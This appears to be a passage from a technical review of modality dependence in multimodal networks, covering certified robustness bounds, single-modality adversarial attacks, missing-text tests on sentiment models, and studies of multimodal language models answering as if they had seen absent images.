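| CRMT and adversarial | 76.2% | 69.8% | 46.4% | 54.7% | 62.6% |

An attack on the images lowered the jointly trained network's performance by 2.7 percentage points, while an attack of the same numerical size on the sound lowered it by 53.3. This comparison alone could mislead, because a change of size 1 in a recording is not obviously equivalent to a change of size 1 in a picture. The removal test, which does not depend on these units, also suggests that the network relies more on sound. Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked examples, made attacks on the sound much less effective but barely helped when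 the sound was missing, probably because every training example still included sound.

Certifiable Robust Multi-modal Training (CRMT) is Yang and colleagues' method for adjusting the margins and the factors separately. In an ordinary classifier, the same weights determine both, so adjusting one disturbs the other. In each modality, CRMT gives each class a unit vector orthogonal to those of the other classes. The representation's component along that vector is the modality's score $s_{k,m}$ for class $k$, and a separate weight $a_{k,m}$ sets how much that score counts.

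Training then has two steps. The network first learns with the usual cross-entropy loss plus a multiple of

$$L_1 = \log \sum_m \sum_{k \neq y} e^{\,s_{k,m} - s_{y,m}},$$

averaged over the training examples, where $y$ is the correct class. The largest exponent dominates this sum, and it belongs to whichever modality separates the correct class least well from a wrong one. The weaker encoder thus gets an error signal of its own. Afterwards CRMT freezes the encoders and class directions and adjusts only the weights $a_{k,m}$, so as to raise the average bound.

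Accuracy rose most when the sound was missing, from 23.0% to 59.1%. Attacks on the sound remained far more harmful than attacks on the images. Results on other data were weaker. Under simultaneous PGD attacks on both modalities, CRMT raised accuracy from 5.6% to 12.4% on VGGSound, but only from 43.1% to 43.3% on UCF101, where the modalities are images and motion. Adversarial training alone reached 40.9% on VGGSound and 59.8% on UCF101.

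Yang and colleagues also tested the steps separately. The right-angled classifier alone did not make the network more robust. Adjusting the weights without enlarging the margins only slightly reduced the difference in how vulnerable the modalities were. As in the invented example, shifting weight to the audio achieves little if the audio encoder has learned little.

### Where the bound stops applying

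The bound guarantees that no change to the text smaller than 2.07 can alter the skewed model's answer. The smallest change that does alter it may be much larger, because $t_m$ describes a worst case that may not occur for a given clip. A model with a higher bound is therefore not always more robust. Calculating the sensitivity of a deep network also takes a lot of computation. A successful attack proves that a change of its size can alter the answer, but a failed attack doesn't rule this out. *MMCert* (2024) derives a guarantee in another way, for an ensemble of predictions.

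The formula also assumes that changing the text does not affect the audio's margin. This assumption fails if the network mixes its modalities before the last layer. Yang and colleagues extend the bound to such networks by adding cross-sensitivities. For a change to the text alone, the denominator becomes $c_1 t_{11} + c_2 t_{21}$, where $t_{21}$ measures how far the text can move the audio's margin. Equal factors no longer limit the damage, because a corrupted transcript can also distort how the network interprets the voice. This limits how far the theory applies to multimodal language models, which mix modalities in every attention layer. In a small transformer that mixes sound and images, Yang and colleagues could use only the margin-enlarging step of CRMT, which raised accuracy under attacks on the sound from 22.8% to only 23.7%.

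Pixels and sound samples can change by arbitrarily small amounts, but text changes in discrete steps, such as from "good" to "bad". The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) notes that the usual definition of sensitivity therefore does not directly apply to text, and describes a replacement based on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. In *Certified Robustness Under Bounded Levenshtein Distance*, Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher (2025) used edit distance to derive a bound of the same form for convolutional text classifiers. If the score difference is $g$ and one edit can change it by at most $G$, the answer stays the same for up to $\lfloor g/G \rfloor$ edits.

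Their guarantees cover only a few edits. On the AG-News dataset, the method could certify a correct answer against any single edit for 38.8% of texts, and against any two edits for 13.9%. Edit distance is also a poor measure of how much a text's meaning has changed. Replacing one letter in "I will not watch it again" turns "not" into "now" and reverses the meaning, while several misspellings elsewhere in the sentence might leave it intact.

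For this reason, Yang and colleagues used gradient attacks on only the images in their one experiment with text. The networks classified food in the Food101 dataset from a photograph and a text. The jointly trained network scored 82.2% with both inputs, 78.3% without the image and 5.0% without the text. CRMT raised accuracy without the text to only 7.6% and slightly lowered accuracy without the image, to 77.8%. PGD on the image lowered the jointly trained network's accuracy to 72.8%, below the 78.3% it scored with no image, so a modality with little influence on ordinary answers can evidently still reduce accuracy when attacked.

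### Attacks on a single modality

Attacks on networks with three inputs show this more clearly. In *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022) perturbed one modality in the most damaging way they could find and left the other two intact. On CMU-MOSI, a network that joined the features of text, voice and face correctly classified 79.8% of clips as positive or negative. Replacing one word per sentence reduced this to 39.5%, well below the 50% expected from guessing. For comparison, they trained networks on only the two unperturbed modalities.

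| Attacked modality | Three-modality network under attack | Network trained without that modality |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 39.5% | 69.8% |
| Video | 51.2% | 73.4% |
| Audio | 56.9% | 78.6% |

The attack on text did the most damage, as one would expect if text dominates. But reliance alone does not explain the audio results. Leaving audio out of training lowers performance by about one percentage point, while attacking it lowers performance by 23. In the bound, $c_m t_m$ can be large even when the factor $c_m$ is small, because the sensitivity $t_m$ may be large.

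Models can also be fragile when their inputs largely duplicate one another. On the driving dataset KITTI, Yang, Lin and colleagues trained a network to detect cars from a camera image and two depth maps, one from a laser scanner and one from a stereo camera. Any two of these inputs were enough for an average precision above 90%, but an attack on one of them lowered the three-input network's precision from 93.5% to 14.3% or less. Fusion by joining features or averaging outputs sets no fixed limit on each modality's contribution, so, unlike in a majority vote, an extreme value in one modality can outweigh correct values in the others.

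Yang, Lin and colleagues therefore added a small network that compares the three representations and estimates which one, if any, does not fit with the others. The fusion layer then gives most weight to a combination that excludes it. Under the attack on text, accuracy on CMU-MOSI rose from 39.5% to 66.1%, close to the 69.8% of the network that never had text. They designed the method for three or more modalities. With only two, a mismatch alone does not show which input to discard.

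A later test makes it still harder to predict fragility from dominance. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, attacked encoded features instead of raw inputs, which let them include text. They scaled each attack to the size of the features, and estimated a modality's vulnerability as

$$\lVert \nabla_{x_m} L \rVert \cdot \lVert x_m \rVert,$$

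the gradient of the loss with respect to the features times the size of the features. On CMU-MOSEI the most vulnerable modality was video. They did not measure which modality the network relied on, but text usually dominates in sentiment models. If it did here too, the dominant modality was not the easiest to attack. Adding a penalty on the gradients to one form of adversarial training raised accuracy under a strong attack from 55.8% to 68.5%. For multimodal language models, the survey *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) likewise reports that attacks on some modalities are more effective than attacks on others.

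These are worst-case results, in which the noise is chosen to maximise the network's loss, so they may not apply to ordinary noise such as wind. Dominance is a better guide to what happens when an entire modality is missing, because the outcome then depends on what the network learned from the other modalities.

### Worse off than without the second modality

Removing an input can hurt a network's performance more than the loss of that input's information explains. *Do More Modalities Always Help?* (Sui, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compared networks trained on text and images with networks of the same design trained on text alone, and tested both without images. It covered nine designs, from simple fusion classifiers to the vision-language model BLIP-2, on three datasets. The network trained on text alone did better in all 27 combinations. Six of the differences were under half a point of F1,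 about as much as scores vary between training runs, so those six are weak evidence, but others were large.

The largest drop was on SNLI-VE, a task of judging whether a sentence is true of a picture. A network that combined the modalities through cross-attention scored 86.6 with both inputs and 66.4 without the image, while its text-only counterpart scored 81.9. The text-only network was only 4.8 points below the full network, so the other 15.5 of the 20.3 points lost come from training with images and then losing them. The high text-only score suggests that many answers can be guessed from the sentences alone, but the same pattern appears on A-OKVQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. Accuracy there was 50.8% with both inputs, 47.2% for the text-only network and 38.9% for the joint network without its image.

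Sui and colleagues also removed the text from the cross-attention networks. The joint network again did worse than one trained on the remaining modality alone, by 3.3 points on memes and 1.7 on chest X-rays. The 4.3-point difference on SNLI-VE is not very informative, because the image-only score was identical in every run. This suggests that the network gave the same answer to every example, as one might expect without the sentence it has to judge.

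To find where the damage lies, Sui and colleagues compared the weights of the joint and text-only networks layer by layer. A singular value decomposition of a layer's weight matrix gives the input directions to which the layer responds most strongly. Let the columns of $V_J$ and $V_T$ be the top $k$ such directions in the joint and the text-only network. The mean angle between the spaces they span is

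$$\bar\theta = \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \arccos \sigma_i\!\left(V_J^{\top} V_T\right),$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th singular value. In the cross-attention network for SNLI-VE, this angle was 16° in one of the layers where text and image interact, and 2° in the final classifier. Across the 27 combinations, larger angles in the interaction layers went with larger losses when the image was missing ($r = 0.91$, after standardising within each family of designs). Examples that the networks got wrong without the image also tended to have smaller margins at these layers, before the classifier had processed them.

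The correlation also has a harmless explanation. The loss is the total drop from full input to text alone, so it includes the effect of losing the information in the image. If the image is useful for a task, training will probably change the interaction layers more, and removing the image will cause a larger drop, even if the network has learned nothing harmful.

An intervention gives better evidence. Sui and colleagues took one interaction layer of each joint network and rotated its main input directions three quarters of the way towards those of the text-only network. On SNLI-VE, this raised the cross-attention network's score without the image from 66.4 to 74.4 and changed its score with both inputs by only 0.1, so that layer must have caused part of the loss. It is less clear whether the angle is the reason. A control edit that interpolated between the same directions in a straight line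 reached only 66.8, yet by Sui and colleagues' own formulas the two edits produce directions within about four degrees of each other. In BLIP-2, the rotation changed the score by only 0.01 points. Sui and colleagues suggest that the dependence can be less concentrated in a single layer in such architectures than in fusion classifiers.

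## Removing or adding noise to one modality in a trained classifier

The most direct way to measure a trained classifier's dependence on a modality is to damage that modality in the test data and score the model again. This requires no retraining and, unlike the robustness bound, no estimate of how sensitive the encoders are. Hazarika and colleagues proposed two such checks for sentiment models. The missing-modality check blanks one modality, and the noisy-modality check adds random noise to it. Both are simple to run, but the drop in score also depends on the tester's choices, such as what replaces the missing input and how many clips to damage.

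### The two checks, step by step

The tester starts with a trained model and its usual test set. For each clip, the text encoder (here BERT, a language model pre-trained on large amounts of text) turns the transcript into a representation $u$. The tester picks 30% of the clips at random, replaces their text representation with

$$\hat{u} = 0 \qquad \text{or} \qquad \hat{u} = u + \varepsilon, \quad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, 1),$$

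and runs the rest of the network unchanged. In the noisy version, every coordinate of $u$ gets its own random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The sound and picture stay intact in all clips, and so does the text in the other 70%.

Hazarika and colleagues ran both checks on five models and averaged the results over three runs. Besides MISA, they tested BBFN, which fuses text with sound and text with picture in two separate pairs; Self-MM, which also learns a prediction from each modality alone; MMIM, which trains its representations to share information; and MulT, in which each modality attends to the others. With intact inputs, the models scored between 82 and 86 on F1. Blanking the text in 30% of the clips, a share chosen arbitrarily, lowered F1 by 9.4 to 12.2 points on CMU-MOSI and by 6.6 to 10.6 on CMU-MOSEI. Noise lowered it by 8.4 to 10.0 points on CMU-MOSI and by 8.0 to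 9.6 on CMU-MOSEI.

These drops show that all five models depend on text, but not that they depend on it more than on audio or video, because both checks damaged only the text. Hazarika and colleagues compared the modalities in just one experiment, where they removed each of MISA's modalities in turn from the whole test set, and only removing the text mattered. They did not repeat the experiment on the other four models, and they never added noise to the audio or video.

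Whether noise or blanking looks worse depends on the metric. On CMU-MOSI, noise lowered F1 less than blanking did in four of the five models, but it lowered the correlation between predicted and true sentiment more in all five. MulT's correlation fell by 0.113 with blank text and by 0.295 with noisy text. This is probably because blank text leads to similar, moderate predictions for all damaged clips, while noise scatters the predictions and puts some far from the true values. F1 depends only on whether each prediction falls on the right side of zero, so it reflects little of this difference.

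### How a 30% test dilutes the damage

A drop of 11.53 points, from 82.40, is what blanking the text cost MISA on CMU-MOSI. It looks moderate because 70% of the clips were undamaged. If the score were a simple average over clips, and a share $q$ of them were damaged, then

$$s_{\text{damaged}} = s_{\text{intact}} - \frac{\Delta}{q},$$

where $\Delta$ is the overall drop. With $q = 0.3$, the damaged clips lost $11.53 / 0.3 \approx 38$ points, which puts them at about 44. For a choice between positive and negative, that is no better than guessing.

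F1 is not a simple average, so 44 is only an approximation. Another check is to compare the drop with what a model would lose if it gave every damaged clip the same answer. About 57.8% of the non-neutral clips in the CMU-MOSI test set are negative, judging by the scores of several collapsed models in *Senti-iFusion* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2025). Suppose a model is right on 82.4% of the intact clips in each class. Its overall F1 would fall by about 8 points if it called all the damaged clips negative, and by about 12 if it called them all positive. The five models' drops all lie roughly within this range, so the check gives no sign that any of them used the speaker's voice or face when the text was gone.

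Hazarika and colleagues also damaged smaller shares of the test set. If the arithmetic is right, doubling the share from 15% to 30% should double the drop. On CMU-MOSEI the drop about doubled for every model; MISA's went from 4.10 to 8.45 points. On CMU-MOSI it grew by a factor of about 2.5 to 3.4. MISA lost 3.99 points there at 15% damage, which implies an accuracy of about 56% on damaged clips, instead of the 44% implied by the 30% test. The CMU-MOSI test set has only 686 clips, so 15% is about 100 of them, and the result depends on which ones the tester happens to pick. Both estimates are close to guessing, but the 12-point difference is a reason not to compare models using a single 30% test. Damaging the whole test set, or scoring damaged and intact clips separately, would make the arithmetic unnecessary.

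### Retraining on damaged text

Hazarika and colleagues then tried to repair the models with modality perturbation. In each batch of training clips, they blanked the text representation of 15% and added noise to that of another 15%. Afterwards they repeated the two checks. The table gives the loss of F1 before and after retraining, with 30% of the test clips damaged. (The study's main table seems to have swapped two of MISA's rows, so MISA's figures come from its appendix.)

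| Model | MOSI, text missing | MOSI, text noisy | MOSEI, text missing | MOSEI, text noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MISA | 11.53 → 11.67 | 9.96 → 10.10 | 8.45 → 8.36 | 8.26 → 0.19 |
| BBFN | 10.55 → 7.28 | 8.58 → 0.16 | 10.57 → 7.88 | 9.62 → 0.23 |
| Self-MM | 11.74 → 9.66 | 8.35 → 0.58 | 9.04 → 6.86 | 9.48 → 1.02 |
| MMIM | 9.37 → 10.48 | 9.55 → 8.88 | 8.15 → 6.62 | 9.18 → 4.41 |
| MulT | 12.17 → 9.63 | 8.99 → 6.13 | 6.60 → 7.03 | 7.95 → −0.02 |

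Averaged over the ten cases, the loss from noise fell from 9.0 points to 3.2, and in six cases it almost vanished. The loss from missing text fell only from 9.8 to 8.5.

A network can learn to use noisy text features because they still carry information about the text. Suppose that each of 768 coordinates, the size of a standard BERT vector, is on average 0.1 higher than usual in positive clips and 0.1 lower in negative ones. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is much larger than the shift in any single coordinate. But the sum of all 768 shifts up or down by about 77, while the noise in that sum has a standard deviation of only $\sqrt{768} \approx 28$. A network that learns to add up the coordinates would get about 0.3% of the clips wrong.

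The encoder may also learn to reduce the effect of the noise by making its representations larger. The noise has a fixed size, so making the representations ten times larger makes the noise ten times smaller relative to them. Hazarika and colleagues do not report the size of the representations before and after retraining, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from this. Larger representations would not help with a speech recogniser's mistakes, which change the words before they reach the encoder.

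Neither method helps when the text is replaced with a zero vector, because that vector is the same for every clip and multiplying it by ten changes nothing. The network can then use only the sound and picture, which may not reveal what the words were. Kong, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware Multimodal Sentiment Prediction Under Local Modality Missingness*, trained a network called RM-Net to reconstruct short gaps in one modality from everything that remained. It recovered up to 41% of the variance in missing picture features and up to 8% for sound, but for text it did slightly worse than a constant guess.

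Even the modest gains on missing text may not mean the models had learned to use voice and face. BBFN's loss from missing text on CMU-MOSI fell from 10.55 to 7.28 points, but a model that switched from guessing at random to calling every damaged clip negative would improve by a point or two without learning anything about faces. The amount of perturbation in training had no consistent effect. Hazarika and colleagues judged 15% blank and 15% noisy clips the best mixture, but with 5% of each, MulT lost 5.12 points on CMU-MOSI when text was missing, compared with 9.63 with the larger mixture.

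They also concluded that retraining does not reduce performance on intact inputs. F1 fell by only 0.4 points on average, but MMIM lost 1.4 points on CMU-MOSI and 1.7 on CMU-MOSEI. In *MissMAC-Bench*, Lin, Lu and colleagues (2026) write that such methods often reduce performance on complete inputs. They also object that training on simulated gaps exposes the model in advance to the kind of gaps used in the test. This objection applies here, since the same zeros and the same noise appear in both training and testing. A fairer test would use one kind of damage in training and another in testing, such as real errors from a speech recogniser.

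### Comparing with a model that never had the text

A low score without text can mean that the model failed to learn from the other modalities or that they contain little to learn. To tell these apart, the tester needs a unimodal baseline, a network trained on the remaining modality alone. (How much sound and picture can support in sentiment analysis is a question for later, when deciding whether the dependence is a fault.)

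Ma, Ren and colleagues (2022) made this comparison in *Are Multimodal Transformers Robust to Missing Modality?* with ViLT, a Transformer that processes text tokens and image patches in a single sequence. They trained it on three datasets with complete inputs, then removed the text from most of the test examples. In MM-IMDb, the model predicts a film's genres from its poster and plot description. In UPMC Food-101, it identifies which of 101 dishes a photograph and its accompanying text show. In Hateful Memes, it predicts whether a meme is hateful, and the dataset includes examples designed to defeat any model that uses only the picture or only the caption.

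| Dataset and score | All texts present | 30% of texts present | 10% of texts present | Network trained on images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-IMDb, macro F1 | 55.3 | 31.2 | 23.1 | 35.0 |
| Food-101, accuracy | 91.9 | 65.9 | 58.4 | 71.5 |
| Hateful Memes, AUROC | 70.2 | 60.2 | 58.0 | 56.3 |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores for each genre. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that the model rates a randomly chosen hateful meme as more hateful than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 50.

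On MM-IMDb, the joint network scored lower than the image-only network, even though it received all the same images plus 30% of the texts. The images alone were enough for a score of 35.0, so a lack of information does not explain the joint network's lower score.

Accuracy is a true average, so for Food-101 the dilution formula is exact, provided that the texts go missing at random. With 30% of the texts present, the examples without text must have an accuracy of

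$$\frac{65.9 - 0.3 \times 91.9}{0.7} \approx 54.8\%.$$

The same calculation with 10% of the texts gives 54.7%, so the two measurements agree. The image-only network reached 71.5%, so the joint network got about 17 points less from the same photographs. Sui and colleagues later found the same kind of deficit in all the designs they tested, though it was sometimes very small.

Hateful Memes shows the opposite pattern, with the joint network above the baseline even when 90% of the texts are missing. Text does not dominate on this dataset, since a network trained on captions alone scored 58.3, close to the 56.3 for images alone, and both scores are far below the 70.2 for the two together.

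In a separate table, Ma and colleagues list a score of 35.0 on MM-IMDb for the joint network with no text, which is hard to reconcile with its score of 23.1 when a tenth of the texts are present. The image-only network also scores exactly 35.0, so they may have copied that baseline into the wrong row. The results across different shares of missing text are therefore the more reliable evidence.

Ma and colleagues also tried three ways to make the network more robust. Changing the layer at which text and images first interact had mixed effects. With 30% of the texts available, combining them with the images at the last layer instead of the first raised accuracy on Food-101 from 65.9% to 69.1%, but lowered the score on Hateful Memes from 60.2 to 57.8 and made no real difference on MM-IMDb. Training with 70% of the texts missing raised the score on MM-IMDb from 31.2 to 40.4, but lowered accuracy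 on Food-101 to 44.3%, possibly because the network had too little text to learn from.

Their own method, which trains the network to predict the label from the image, from the text and from both, worked better. Each task has its own summary token, and a mask on the attention layers stops the image-only token from drawing on the text. The method also searches for the best layer at which to fuse the two modalities. With only 10% of the texts, it scored 37.3 on MM-IMDb and 73.3% on Food-101, slightly above the image-only networks. Without the mask, the MM-IMDb score was 23.0, no better than with ordinary training. The image-only task gives the image pathway an error signal that the text cannot reduce, which the pathway needs if the gradient argument is right.

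### What to put in place of the text

Once a modality is gone, something usually has to fill its place in the network, and each option simulates a different fault.

| Replacement | What it simulates | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | A channel that delivers nothing | The network may never have received such an input in training |
| The average representation | A channel that delivers nothing | The network may process it as a real, neutral statement |
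| Another clip's text | A well-formed but false transcript | The drop includes the harm done by the false text |
| Random noise | Interference | The severity depends on the size of the representation |
| Text with words deleted before encoding | A recogniser that misses words | The encoder has to process every damaged text again |

In a Transformer, a mask can also stop the other tokens from attending to the missing ones, so those don't need placeholders.

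Zeros can be an unnatural input. BERT doesn't produce a vector of zeros for any sentence, so part of the drop in performance may come from the unfamiliar input rather than the lost words. This problem is worse when comparing modalities. In the subset of CMU-MOSEI that Kong and colleagues used, about 8% of the audio positions and 13% of the video positions in the training data were already all zeros, because of silence, absent faces or earlier gaps. Training on such data exposes a network to zeros in audio and video but not in text, so zeroing all three probably exaggerates the network's dependence on text.

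Zeros can also stand for something other than missing data. Researchers often rescale features so that each has a mean of 0. Kong and colleagues point out that a row of zeros then describes an average face, and the network cannot distinguish it from a real one, so they replace missing positions with a learned marker. Repeating the check with zeros, averages and a marker would show how much of a drop is due to the replacement.

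The size of the noise is just as arbitrary. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 is twice as large as the signal if the coordinates of a text vector are typically about 0.5 in size, but a fifth as large if they are typically about 5. The same setting can therefore be severe for one model and mild for another. A tester can avoid this by expressing the noise as a multiple of the coordinates' standard deviation and testing several multiples.

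Hazarika and colleagues also altered the text representation at different points across the five sentiment models. In MISA, they changed the text vector just before its projection into shared and private spaces, while in BBFN and MulT they changed a whole sequence of word vectors. If each word vector gets independent noise and a later layer averages 12 of them, the noise shrinks to about 0.29 of its original size. Small differences between models in the noisy-modality check are therefore not good evidence about which is more robust.

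### Losing part of the text

Whether the tester removes words before or after encoding matters even more when only some of the words are missing. BERT adjusts the vector of each word according to the words around it. If the tester deletes the vector for "not" after encoding, the vectors for "watch it again" may still contain information about the deleted word. Kong and colleagues measured this effect on their validation set. In each clip, they masked a continuous 40% of the positions in one or more modalities. Masking after encoding did no apparent harm, with a macro F1 of 0.639 compared with 0.634 for intact clips. When they deleted the characters from the transcript and encoded what was left, the score fell to 0.607.

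They also varied the amount of missing data from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%, with five training runs and five positions for the gap. The error here is the core network's mean absolute error on the −3 to +3 scale.

| What is missing | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| All video | 0.604 |
| All audio | 0.611 |
| 80% of the text | 0.648 |
| All text | 0.801 |

Raising the share of missing text from 80% to 100% did more harm than raising it from zero to 80%. The leak probably explains part of this, because Kong and colleagues again masked the text after encoding, and a few surviving vectors can convey the gist of a sentence. The position of the gap mattered less. Averaged over gaps of 30% and 50%, the error was 0.616 for a gap at the start, 0.593 in the middle and 0.607 at the end.

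RM-Net has a gate meant to adapt to missing data by weighting each modality by how complete and reliable it appears. Yet as the share of missing text rose from 10% to 90%, the average weight on text rose slightly, from 0.531 to 0.548. The gate did not shift weight away from damaged text, and only a test with damaged inputs could reveal this.

A "missing rate" of 30% can also mean different things in different papers. Hazarika and colleagues remove all the text from 30% of the clips and leave the rest intact. In *Towards Robust Multimodal Sentiment Analysis with Incomplete Data*, Zhang, Wang and Yu (2024) erase 30% of each modality in every clip, replacing the missing sound and picture data with zeros and the missing words with BERT's unknown-word marker. An average CMU-MOSI clip would lose about four of its 12 words. Lin and colleagues count whole missing modalities across the dataset, so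 1,000 clips with three modalities each would lose 900 of their 3,000 inputs, with at least one left in every clip. Given how unevenly the error grows in Kong and colleagues' results, scores from these three tests are not comparable.

### When the model gives every clip the same answer

A model without its text input may stop distinguishing between clips. Li and colleagues tested six models on CMU-MOSI with increasing numbers of modalities missing. At a missing rate of 0.9, Self-MM rated most clips as weakly negative, whatever they contained. Its accuracy still looked good because most test clips are negative.

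A collapsed model can even have higher accuracy than one whose answers vary. With only the picture available, Zhang, Wang and Yu's model LNLN had an accuracy of 57.8% and an F1 of 42.3, exactly what a model gets by calling every clip negative. Li and colleagues' own model, Senti-iFusion, had an accuracy of 57.6% and an F1 of 57.4, and its answers did vary from clip to clip. Calling every clip positive gives an accuracy of 42.2% and an F1 of 25.1. A tester who knows these values can recognise a constant answer. It also helps to report the correlation and the distribution of predictions alongside any accuracy.

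Both values appear in the largest recent comparison. Lin and colleagues tested 27 methods for handling missing modalities on four datasets, training each model once and averaging over ten random seeds. The table shows some of their results for models that encode text with BERT.

| Method and dataset | Text only, F1 | Audio and video only, F1 | Audio and video only, correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
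| BBFN, MOSI | 84.5 | 42.3 | −0.005 |
| MissModal, MOSI | 84.4 | 25.1 | 0.043 |
| GCNet, MOSI | 85.0 | 57.2 | 0.385 |
| P-RMF, MOSEI | 84.7 | 73.8 | 0.459 |
| GMD, MOSEI | 85.1 | 48.5 | 0.427 |

Hazarika and colleagues retrained BBFN, among other models, and Lin and colleagues trained it with the same kind of random masking. Without text, Lin and colleagues' version classified every CMU-MOSI clip as negative. This fits the suspicion that masking had mostly trained BBFN to give a new default answer, although the two versions differ because Lin and colleagues used different audio and visual features.

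Removing text does not always make a model collapse. GCNet's predictions on CMU-MOSI were still related to the true sentiment, but it is one of two methods that were given information about the gaps during training. On CMU-MOSEI, which has more than ten times as many training clips, many methods kept an F1 above 70 without text. Dataset size may be the reason, since the sound and picture encoders have few clips to learn from in a small dataset.

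GMD's result on CMU-MOSEI shows that F1 can also understate a model's ability. If about 63% of the clips are positive, a model that called every clip positive would get the same F1 score as GMD, 48.5. But GMD's predictions still rose and fell with the speakers' sentiment, with a correlation of 0.427, so it could still use voice and face. Almost all of its predictions were on the same side of zero, and shifting them by a constant might restore much of the F1 score.

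Other recent work also finds that text matters most on these two datasets. *Robust Incomplete Multimodal Sentiment Analysis via Iterative Proxy Correction* (2026) reports that every combination of inputs that included text did better than audio, video or both together, even though the model had trained with randomly missing modalities. On the Chinese dataset CH-SIMS, however, *Multimodal Sentiment Analysis based on Multi-channel and Symmetric Mutual Promotion Feature Fusion* (2026) found little difference between text-only and picture-only models.

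Lin and colleagues also replaced BERT (110 million parameters) with DeBERTaV3-large (434 million) and concluded that larger language models may worsen the imbalance. On CMU-MOSEI, LNLN's F1 with text alone rose from 84.3 to 87.2, while its F1 with only sound and picture fell from 71.7 to 70.2, so about two thirds of the widening gap came from better use of text. On CMU-MOSI, its F1 without text fell much further, from 48.7 to 26.1, but the correlation was below 0.1 with either language model, so most of that fall reflects a change from one nearly useless set of predictions to another.

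## Testing a multimodal language model without its image

In a blind test of a multimodal language model, the tester sends the question as text and leaves out the picture, with no placeholder. Unlike a sentiment classifier, the model can reply that the picture is missing. If it describes a picture instead, a user whose upload failed can't tell from the answer. Testers can do the same for sound and video by using a silent soundtrack or black frames.

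With the image removed, a tester can count how often the model answers as if it had seen one, or how many benchmark questions it answers correctly. The number of correct answers depends as much on the questions as on the model.

### Describing pictures that do not exist

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) call an answer a "mirage" if it describes an absent image without any sign of doubt. They distinguish this from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an input that exists. To measure mirages, they wrote Phantom-0, a set of 200 open-ended questions in 20 categories, including chest X-rays, birds, handwriting and circuit diagrams. They sent each question with no image, no further instructions and no hint that anything was missing. GPT-5 then judged whether each reply mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty. The mirage rate is the share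 of replies that did neither.

The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, and on average they described absent images more than 60% of the time. Gemini-3-Pro gave the number of a Texas licence plate and reported 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 answered kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered heart muscle when asked what tissue a microscope slide showed. Rates may differ for newer models.

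The rate also depends on the prompt. When Asadi and colleagues added a common instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models reached 90% to 100%. The models reported missing images more often in chat interfaces than through the programming interface, but this difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was one attachment.

Strict output formats have a similar effect. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test on CharXiv, a benchmark of questions about charts, with the charts removed. GPT-5.2 Thinking made up answers more often than earlier models did, partly because some prompts required a strict format, such as only an integer, which left no room to say that the chart was missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) reports the same effect in the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B. An instruction to answer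 directly raised its mirage rate from 44.7% to 89.9%.

A model that diagnoses a medical image it never received can cause false alarms. Asadi and colleagues told Gemini-3-Pro that an image was attached when none was, and asked for a diagnosis 200 times for each of five kinds of image. "Normal" and replies with no diagnosis were among the most common results, but replies that named a disease outnumbered them. The diseases included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

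Ahmed and colleagues tested ten open models with all-black images and with real images that did not belong to the question. The overall mirage rate ranged from 45.0% for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 88.2% for Idefics3-8B. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate was 73.9% on black images, 37.5% on wrong images from the same field, and 23.7% on images from another field. Larger versions did better overall, with rates of 38.6% at 32 billion parameters and 28.1% at 72 billion.

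These figures are probably too high. Human annotators checked 420 replies and confirmed only about 60% of the mirages that Ahmed and colleagues' judge had flagged. They confirmed 48% of those flagged by a second judge, which used Asadi and colleagues' template and was given only the reply, so it could not distinguish an invented description from a correct description of the wrong image. Phantom-0 contains no images, so this error cannot inflate its rates, although others might.

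### Why training permits invented images

Ahmed and colleagues trace the behaviour to the training loss. Let $Q$ be the question, $V$ the image and $A$ the answer. The lowest average loss that any model can reach is the entropy $H(A \mid Q, V)$, the uncertainty about the answer that remains once the question and image are known. For a model that ignores the image, the lowest is $H(A \mid Q)$. The difference is

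$$H(A \mid Q) - H(A \mid Q, V) = I(A; V \mid Q),$$

which is the information that the image adds to the question. In the decomposition introduced earlier, it equals $U_V + S$.

This difference is small when the question gives away most of the answer, so a model gains less from reading the image. In VQA, 87% of the answers to questions that begin "Do you see a" are "yes". A model that knows only this has a loss at most 0.56 bits per question higher than a perfect model's. If "yes" and "no" were equally common, the gap could be a full bit.

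Every training question comes with the right image, so the loss also never penalises what the model answers without one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the model answers as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question. This would explain why models so often describe disease in scans they were not given, since people tend to collect medical images that show something notable. However, they assume this averaging and do not derive it from the loss.

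One of their experiments supports the idea that ordinary training does not teach a model to decline to answer when the image is missing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B only on questions with the correct images. Its accuracy on such questions rose from 49.0% to 56.2%, but its mirage rate also rose, from 44.7% to 96.4%.

### How much accuracy remains

Asadi and colleagues also ran blind tests on existing benchmarks. They define the mirage score as

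$$\text{mirage score} = \frac{\text{accuracy without images}}{\text{accuracy with images}}.$$

MicroVQA, for example, has 1,042 multiple-choice questions about microscope images. GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of them (456) correctly without the images and 61.5% with the images. Its mirage score is therefore $43.8 / 61.5 \approx 71\%$.

GPT-5.1, Gemini-2.5-Pro, Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 were tested with and without images on six benchmarks. MMMU-Pro, Video-MMMU and Video-MME cover academic subjects and general video, while VQA-RAD, MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM cover radiology, microscopy and medicine in general. Averaged over the benchmarks, the models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy without images. The average share kept on each benchmark ranged from 60% to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were at the upper end.

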